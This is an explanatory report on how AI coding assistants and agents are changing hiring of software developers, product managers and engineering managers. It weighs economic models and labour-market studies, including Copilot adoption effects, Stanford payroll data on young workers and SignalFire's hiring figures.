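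AI could also help the junior. If a tool explained the system to the junior and cut the senior's part to 15 minutes, the junior could direct the agent for an hour and a half at a total cost of $105 and would be cheaper again. Gans finds that AI can change how tasks are divided into jobs without automating any of them, by reducing the context lost when work is handed over. Whether AI favors the senior or the junior depends on whether agents need the senior's unwritten knowledge or can supply it to others.

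In Gans's model, a machine that anybody can connect to through standard interfaces splits a job apart, while one that depends on the worker's own context tends to widen the job. A developer maintaining ten-year-old code is closer to the second case, and a product manager can be too when the context is what customers said last week.

iKang Healthcare, a Chinese company that runs more than 150 preventive medicine branches and interprets 7 to 8 million medical images a year, has already divided work in this way. *AI Didn't Replace the Radiologist. It Replaced the Junior One* (Gong, Li and Liu, 2026) describes how iKang gave the first reading to AI and reduced its number of radiologists. Senior radiologists still review the AI's readings. According to the HKU Centre for AI, Management and Organization, which published the case, missed diagnoses fell, and iKang raised the basic pay of the radiologists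 it kept.

The Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, increased its radiology staff by 55% over the past decade, even though the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had predicted in 2016 that AI would make radiologists obsolete. iKang's radiologists mostly read large numbers of routine screening images, whereas hospital radiologists also talk to patients and advise surgeons. Developers who build similar small features for many clients may be more like iKang's radiologists, while those who look after one complicated product may be more like Mayo's.

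### Agents that need supervision

Who gains also depends on whether AI can work alone. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, Ide and Talamàs (2024) model companies in which less knowledgeable people try to solve problems first and pass the ones they can't solve to more knowledgeable people, called solvers, who spend their time on these exceptions. Helping takes time, so each solver can support only a limited number of people.

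Ide and Talamàs compare three kinds of AI:

- AI that can only advise helps the least knowledgeable people most, because it answers their hard questions and can't compete for their work.
- Basic AI that works alone knows about as much as an ordinary worker. It harms the least knowledgeable people, who must compete with it, while the most knowledgeable use it in place of human workers.
- Advanced AI that works alone knows as much as a solver. It helps both the least and the most knowledgeable, but the weakest solvers lose their role and return to routine work.

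Total output is higher when AI can work alone, so rules that kept people in charge of every step would protect weaker workers but leave everyone else worse off.

To apply this to software, suppose problems range in difficulty from 1 to 100. A product manager can solve those up to 20, a junior developer up to 50, a senior developer up to 80, and the company's best engineer up to 95. If an agent working alone can solve those up to 50, companies will use agents in place of juniors and send everything harder to the seniors. A product manager with the agent can build simple things but needs a senior for the rest. If agents reach 80, the product manager can get nearly everything from them. The senior's help is then worth little, and only the best engineer is still scarce.

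A developer's edge in using AI is therefore most valuable at the middle stage, when agents are good enough to delegate to but still need human help. Juniors gained most in the autocomplete results, which fits the case of AI that can only advise. At the end of 2026, agents seem close to advanced for small internal tools but basic for large, old systems, where they still struggle with design. A product manager might therefore be able to complete one project without a developer but not the next.

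This model, too, places everyone on one scale of knowledge, so a product manager is just someone who knows less about software. It leaves out what the product manager knows about customers, although no agent can solve a problem that nobody has told it about. The model also assumes that computing power is plentiful compared with human time. If agents stay expensive to run, companies will have less reason to replace cheaper staff with them.

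### What happened when companies bought Copilot?

Raymond and Dillon's *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) is the closest test of these ideas on developers. It covers 5,425 large companies that used GitHub's platform for managing code, before and after GitHub launched Copilot for businesses in January 2023. In a simple comparison, companies that bought Copilot employed 1.8% more software engineers afterwards. But they were already growing before they bought it, so the increase doesn't show that Copilot created jobs.

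To get around this, Raymond and Dillon used the dates when each company's GitHub contract was due for review. GitHub had set these dates before Copilot existed, and its salespeople could offer Copilot at a review. Companies with earlier reviews therefore tended to get Copilot sooner, for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans.

Twelve months after a review, hiring for technical jobs was about 8% lower than it would otherwise have been. The review had raised Copilot adoption by only 19 percentage points, so if it affected hiring only through Copilot, the effect on the companies that adopted Copilot because of it must have been much larger. Raymond and Dillon estimate that technical hiring at those companies fell by 36% (confidence interval 3% to 65%). Hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 45% (1% to 85%). They found no change in hiring of accountants or financial analysts, which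 suggests that the reviews didn't coincide with general cutbacks.

Hiring of junior systems and infrastructure workers, who write less code, didn't detectably change. That fits Gans's account better than a general reluctance to hire beginners, because hiring fell where juniors' main task was the one Copilot did. The evidence is still uncertain, because the estimates are very imprecise and the gap between the effects on junior and senior software engineers falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Most of the period studied also came before agents, when Copilot could do much less on its own.

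*Firms' GitHub Copilot adoption and labor market outcomes for software engineers*, published in *Contemporary Economic Policy*, points the other way. Companies that adopted Copilot were 3% to 5% more likely to hire a software engineer in a given month, mainly because of entry-level hires. But this is an association, and Raymond and Dillon's simple comparison shows how growing companies can produce this kind of association. The two studies also measured hiring differently. A company that hires one engineer every month is more likely to hire in a given month than one that hires five every other month, but it hires fewer people.

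New recruits in the *Contemporary Economic Policy* study had about 5% more skills outside programming and no fewer coding skills. Probabl's *How AI coding assistants are reshaping enterprise demand for skills*, an interview with one of the researchers, lists communication, project management and domain expertise among these other skills. If employers are asking for broader skills, they may be adding some coordination work to developers' jobs, which would put pressure on product managers as well as on developers who only write code.

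Raymond and Dillon found no rise in departures and no detectable change in the total number of technical staff after 12 months. The people harmed were those the companies would otherwise have hired, who never got the chance to show how well they could use AI.

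## What has happened to hiring of developers, product managers and managers?

American companies hire less than half as many software engineers as they did in 2022, but the number of software developers has kept growing. The drop in hiring has mainly hurt people early in their careers. Openings for product managers have grown faster than openings for engineers across the technology industry, but the largest companies have cut product hiring far more than engineering hiring. Engineering managers each supervise more people than before. AI could have caused much of this, but so could the end of the pandemic hiring boom.

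### Openings and hires moved in opposite directions

The most recent comparison of the two jobs is *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026), published in Lenny's Newsletter in November. The newsletter is mostly for product managers, and Rachitsky also runs a job board and promotes courses for them, so good news about their prospects helps his business. The figures come from two outside firms. One counts openings at more than 9,000 technology companies worldwide, and the other tracks when people in the United States start and leave jobs.

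Openings for product managers have risen 56% since the start of 2023, compared with 43% for engineers. Growth in engineering openings slowed from 29% in 2024 to 15% in 2025 and 2.5% over the past year, and engineering openings are now below their March level.

American companies hired about 113,000 software engineers between May 2025 and April 2026, down from 239,000 at the 2022 peak. Since January 2024, engineering openings have risen 44% while hires have fallen 17%. Hiring of product managers has also been flat or falling, but it held up best of the five core product roles Rachitsky tracks. Product managers' share of hires in those roles rose from 16% in 2021 to 21%.

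Rachitsky concludes that companies want more good people and are finding them harder to get. But openings can also rise while companies hire fewer people, because the count depends on how long each job stays open. Suppose a company advertises ten jobs a month and takes a month to fill each, so it has about ten openings on any given day. If it later advertises eight a month and takes two months to fill each, it will have about 16 openings. It might be struggling to find candidates, or it might be in no hurry to hire.

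Some openings may not be serious. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), cites research suggesting that generative AI leads employers to post more jobs that they are less committed to filling. Rachitsky's openings are also worldwide while the hires are American, so jobs filled in other countries could explain some of the gap.

### Why SignalFire's figures favour engineers

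SignalFire's *State of Talent Report* (2026) gives almost the opposite picture. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, tracks the careers of more than 650 million people and uses the data to help its start-ups recruit. It compared recent hiring with hiring in 2019 at early-stage start-ups and at 12 large technology companies, including Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft.

| Change in hiring since 2019 | 12 large companies | Early-stage start-ups |
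|---|---|---|
| Engineering | −11% | +7% |
| Product management | −39% | +2% |
| Marketing | −36% | −18% |
| Design | −48% | −22% |

The large companies hire fewer engineers than they did in 2019, even though engineers' share of all their hiring rose from 46% to 55%. For every 100 people these companies hired in 2019, they now hire 75, and the number of engineers among them fell from 46 to about 41. Engineers' share rose because hiring in other jobs fell further.

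SignalFire and Rachitsky can both be right because SignalFire's figures start in 2019, before the boom, and Rachitsky's figures for openings start in 2023, after the crash. Suppose the crash cut openings for product managers from 100 to 40 and openings for engineers from 100 to 60. A 56% rise would then bring openings for product managers to about 62, and a 43% rise would bring openings for engineers to about 86. Openings for product managers would have grown faster but would still be further below their level before the crash.

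The companies covered also differ. Twelve very large companies can cut product managers while thousands of smaller ones hire them, and at SignalFire's start-ups developers and product managers have fared almost equally well.

American job postings for software developers rose almost 15% between February 2025 and the middle of 2026, while postings for all jobs fell 7%, according to Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed. Developer postings were still 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level, which means they had been about 37% below it in February 2025.

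This recovery is much stronger than the 2.5% growth in Rachitsky's engineering openings. Developer jobs may be growing faster outside technology companies, and Indeed includes employers of every kind, such as banks and hospitals. The two comparisons also cover different dates, and Indeed's starts close to the bottom of the slump.

Indeed's researchers note that the recovery began at about the time Anthropic released Claude Code, and that the occupations most exposed to AI lost the most postings between 2022 and 2026 but have generally rebounded most over the past year. Agents may be creating work for people who can direct them, or postings may have recovered most where they had fallen furthest, as often happens after a slump.

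### More developers, despite fewer hires

The official count of American software developers rose about 10%, from 1.53 million in May 2022 to 1.69 million in May 2025, according to *AI has torched the market for junior programmers*, a post on Laurie Voss's blog.

Employment can rise while hiring halves if fewer people leave. For example, a company with 100 developers that loses 25 and hires 30 grows by five. If only 12 leave the next year, it can hire 14 and still grow by two. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that both hiring and departures have fallen since 2022 across age groups and at every level of exposure to AI.

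Employment growth has slowed, though, in occupations that involve a lot of programming. Using the US government's monthly household survey, Federal Reserve economists Crane and Soto (2026) estimate in *AI and Coder Employment* that employment in these jobs is growing about three percentage points a year more slowly than before ChatGPT.

Crane and Soto tried to remove the effect of slumps in particular industries. They calculated how many coders there would be if coders had kept their share of jobs within each industry, then compared that with the actual number. For example, if half of all coders work in an industry that grows by 2% and half in one that grows by 4%, the number of coders should grow by 3%. If it doesn't grow at all, something has affected coders in particular. That could be AI, but it could also be over-hiring, because a company that hired too many engineers in 2021 and the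 right number of accountants would also let coders' share of its jobs fall.

Changes in employment by job title may be more revealing. The number of computer programmers, who mainly write code, fell 16% between May 2024 and May 2025, according to Voss, while web developers fell 11% and software testers 6.5%. The much larger group of software developers grew 2%, and data scientists grew 12%. Some of the programmers may just have new titles, but the pattern fits Autor and Thompson's finding that occupations tend to shrink when they lose many of their tasks.

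### Companies want experienced developers

About 69% of software development postings on Indeed in early 2026 were for senior positions and 4.5% were for entry-level ones, according to Indeed Hiring Lab (2026). Across all occupations, 14% of postings were senior and 46% were entry-level. Senior roles accounted for 71% of the increase in software postings in the year to May 2026.

Entry-level postings in technology were already rare before AI could write code. Their share of technology postings has fallen by only about one percentage point since 2019, while the mid-level share has fallen by 7.7 points. But companies also recruit graduates through universities and internships, and postings may not include those jobs. SignalFire, which counts hires, found that hiring of new graduates had fallen since 2019 by about 65% at large companies and about 76% at start-ups.

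Employers are also asking for skill with AI. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 47% of software postings on Indeed mentioned AI in April. This supports the idea that developers who use AI well are easier to employ, but the skill may not stay scarce for long when so many postings already mention it.

Voss took employment by age from the Stanford team's payroll data. In that release, employment of developers aged 22 to 25 was 19% below its late-2022 peak, while employment had grown in every group over 30, with 14% growth among those aged 41 to 49. In later figures from the same data, the youngest group is more than 20% below its November 2022 level, and developers in their forties are more than 20% above theirs. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which publishes the data, also describes modest declines for the age groups just above the youngest.

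This large fall barely affects the total because few developers are that young. Voss estimates that they make up about 8% of developers, so losing 19% of them removes about 1.5% of all developers, and growth among older developers more than offsets that loss. Age is also an imperfect measure of experience, since someone who learns to program at 35 is a beginner too.

### The Stanford payroll study

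Brynjolfsson and colleagues examined whether the same thing was happening outside software. They used anonymous records from ADP, a payroll company, to follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month from January 2021 to June 2026. They included only companies that were in the records throughout, so that new ADP customers would not look like new jobs.

The researchers ranked occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how many of their tasks a language model could help with, and divided them into five groups. Software developers are in the most exposed group. The researchers compared each group's employment with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

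Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew about 10% in the other three. The study's main result is that young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. That gap was 15% in July 2025. Older workers had no comparable gap, and employment across all ages rose about 4% in the most exposed jobs.

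The gap opened because companies hired fewer young people for exposed jobs. Young workers already in those jobs were no more likely than before to leave or be dismissed. Raymond and Dillon found the same pattern at companies that bought Copilot. Base pay hardly differed between more and less exposed jobs, although the records leave out bonuses and shares, which can be a large part of a developer's pay.

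The researchers also used Anthropic's data to separate occupations in which people hand whole tasks to Claude from those in which they work through tasks with it. Youth employment fell most where people handed over whole tasks, but it had no clear relationship with the second kind of use. Among workers over 40, employment grew slightly more where people worked through tasks with AI.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces the kind of knowledge that textbooks and manuals can teach but makes practical knowledge more useful. People gain practical knowledge by doing a job, learning from mentors and seeing many real cases. A developer at the online shop can learn how to search a database from a manual, but has to learn the quirks of the shop's payment code on the job.

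To test the idea, the researchers scored each occupation on how much it relies on written-down knowledge and on practical knowledge. The first score included required education and formal subjects such as mathematics. The second included required experience, on-the-job training, and activities such as coaching others and resolving conflicts. Employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations that rely more on written-down knowledge, and employment of experienced workers grew faster in those that rely more on practical knowledge. After adjusting for the share of workers with degrees, only the second pattern remains statistically significant.

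This only partly supports the argument that skill with AI tools protects developers. Experience seems to have protected people, but the researchers did not measure how well anyone used AI, and a 23-year-old who is excellent with coding agents belongs to the group that companies stopped hiring. Much of a manager's work is coaching and resolving conflicts, which also depend on practical knowledge, so experience should protect managers as much as developers.

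### Interest rates, over-hiring and other explanations

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Higher rates make it more expensive for companies to borrow and expand. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review by economists at the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), describes two papers that found hiring in occupations exposed to AI fell after the rate rise but before ChatGPT came out.

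Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied by adjusting for how strongly each occupation had reacted to past changes in interest rates. This made almost no difference. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of jobs grew 17.9 percentage points less than in the least exposed fifth without the adjustment, and 17.8 points less with it. The gap also kept widening after rates had peaked. But the researchers acknowledge that their measure of sensitivity to interest rates comes from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how the 2022 rate rises affected office work.

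The second rival explanation is that technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic. When the researchers removed technology companies and computer occupations from the data, the gap remained. That is good evidence that something is happening outside software, but weaker evidence about developers, because over-hiring could still explain their part of the fall.

The timing is better evidence against the idea that the fall is only a correction after a boom. Young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs, relative to the least exposed, rose to about 13 points above its 2018–2019 level by mid-2020. It was back at the 2018–2019 level by November 2022 and has since fallen about 17 points below it. A correction should have stopped at that level, though companies can overshoot.

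Voss argues that neither interest rates nor over-hiring explains why young workers are hurt while people in their forties thrive. But over-hiring could affect the young most, because a company with too many staff usually stops recruiting before it dismisses anyone, and new graduates depend most on recruitment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider this possibility but point out that the gap also appears in AI-exposed jobs that don't require a degree, which people enter at a wider range of ages.

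*AI and Labor Market Trends* (Chandar, 2026) summarizes what happens to the gap in young workers' employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations when the researchers account for each rival explanation. The figures cover the period up to April 2026.

| Accounting for | Growth was slower in the most exposed jobs by |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19% |
| Interest rates | 19% |
| Whether the job can be done from home | 17% |
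| Remote work offered in job adverts | 16% |
| Share of workers with degrees | 10% |
| Interest rates, degrees and remote work together | 9% |

Adjusting for education changes the estimate by far the most. Something other than AI may have hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Or AI may do best at what people learn at university, in which case adjusting for education also removes some of the effect of AI. The researchers can't tell which is right, so the true figure could be anywhere between the estimates with and without this adjustment, or lower if the analysis leaves out another cause.

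ADP's customers also differ from American employers as a whole. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was about 13 percentage points in the payroll data but only about two in a large Census Bureau survey. Most of that difference came from education, health and public administration. In professional, information and financial services, which employ many developers, the two sources nearly matched, at 23 and 21 points.

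Evidence from individual companies gives less support to the AI explanation. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) cites research by Humlum and Vestergaard, who found the same age pattern in Denmark but no link to whether a company encouraged its staff to use AI. The lab also notes that, with the fullest set of adjustments, the American decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024. AI is therefore a poor explanation for the first year of the decline, when it could do little of a junior's work, but a much better one for the later decline.

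### Managers, layoffs and cost cutting

SignalFire found that engineering managers at the 12 large companies now supervise about 12 engineers each, 14% more than in 2019. Engineering managers at start-ups supervise about 15, an increase of 34%. Product managers at the large companies each support 22% more engineers.

For the same number of engineers, those increases imply:

- 12% fewer engineering managers at large companies (1 ÷ 1.14 ≈ 0.88);
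- 25% fewer engineering managers at start-ups (1 ÷ 1.34 ≈ 0.75);
- 18% fewer product managers at large companies (1 ÷ 1.22 ≈ 0.82).

SignalFire says that AI has reduced the need for coordination, and that senior engineers can now earn as much as directors without managing anyone. But comparing 2019 with 2026 can't separate the effects of AI from those of cost cutting, because companies also faced higher interest rates and investors who wanted leaner organizations. The cases of Block, Coinbase and Meta can't separate them either. That would take a study of managers similar to Raymond and Dillon's study of developers.

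Layoffs are just as hard to interpret. Engineers made up less than 30% of the people Block laid off, although they were a larger share of its staff. Cisco cut about 4,000 jobs during a period of record revenue. CTech's *The AI coding apocalypse isn't happening, at least not for experienced engineers* connects Meta's 8,000 cuts to its huge spending on AI infrastructure. Companies can therefore cut jobs to pay for AI even if it does none of the work, and skill with AI gives developers little protection against such cuts.

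Employers attributed only about 4.5% of the layoffs they announced in 2025 to AI, according to Voss. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* argues that layoffs are the wrong place to look for AI's effect on jobs, because dismissing people loses the unwritten knowledge a company needs to use AI well. Companies can shrink more cheaply by not replacing people who leave. SignalFire estimates that about 9% of engineers leave their company each year. At that rate, a company that replaced none of them would shrink without any layoffs to about 75% of its engineers after three years (0.91³ ≈ 0.75).

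### Can experienced developers be replaced in time?

Companies most want senior developers, nearly all of whom began as juniors. SignalFire warns that the industry could be short of technical leaders in five to ten years if it stops training new ones.

Cuts in beginner hiring are easy to overlook because they take years to reduce the number of senior developers. Suppose an industry has 1,000 senior developers and 4% leave the role each year, so it needs 40 replacements. If beginners take six years to become senior and a third drop out before then, companies have to hire 60 beginners a year. If they cut that to 21, the same 65% reduction that SignalFire found at large companies, the number of seniors stays the same for six years because earlier recruits are still being promoted. After that, only 14 new seniors arrive each year, and ten years later about 780 seniors are left. If companies then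 went back to hiring 60 beginners a year, the first of them would take another six years to become senior.

No single company has much reason to prevent this, because it may spend years training a junior developer and then lose them to a competitor that paid for none of the training. There is also no general shortage of experienced candidates yet. SignalFire reports more of them for each opening than at any time in the past decade.

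A shortage of senior developers may never come if agents improve enough that companies need fewer of them. Beginners might also learn elsewhere, such as by starting companies. SignalFire found that recent computer science graduates from leading universities were twice as likely to call themselves founders as those who graduated in 2022. Some employers are also changing their minds about hiring juniors. Voss reports that IBM is tripling its entry-level hiring and giving juniors more work with customers, although Salesforce hired no engineers in its last financial year. If a shortage does come, developers who are already senior will gain because their skills will be scarcer.

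Juniors who do get hired may learn less if AI does their work. Anthropic tested this in a randomized trial with 52 software engineers, most of them junior, who completed short tasks with a programming library they had never used. Half could ask an AI assistant for help, including for finished code. In a quiz afterwards, the AI group scored 50% on average and the others 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, a skill people need to check an agent's work. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

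The trial was small, and participants took the quiz right after the tasks, so it didn't measure what people would remember after a year on the job. The assistant only responded to requests, and an agent that does more of the work on its own could leave people even less to learn from.

People who left the coding or debugging to the assistant generally did badly, while those who asked it to explain ideas or the code it had written did much better. The groups were tiny and people chose their own approach, so the more curious engineers may have learned more whichever approach they used. But if the approach made the difference, a company could let juniors use AI and still train them, provided it gave them time to ask why the code works.
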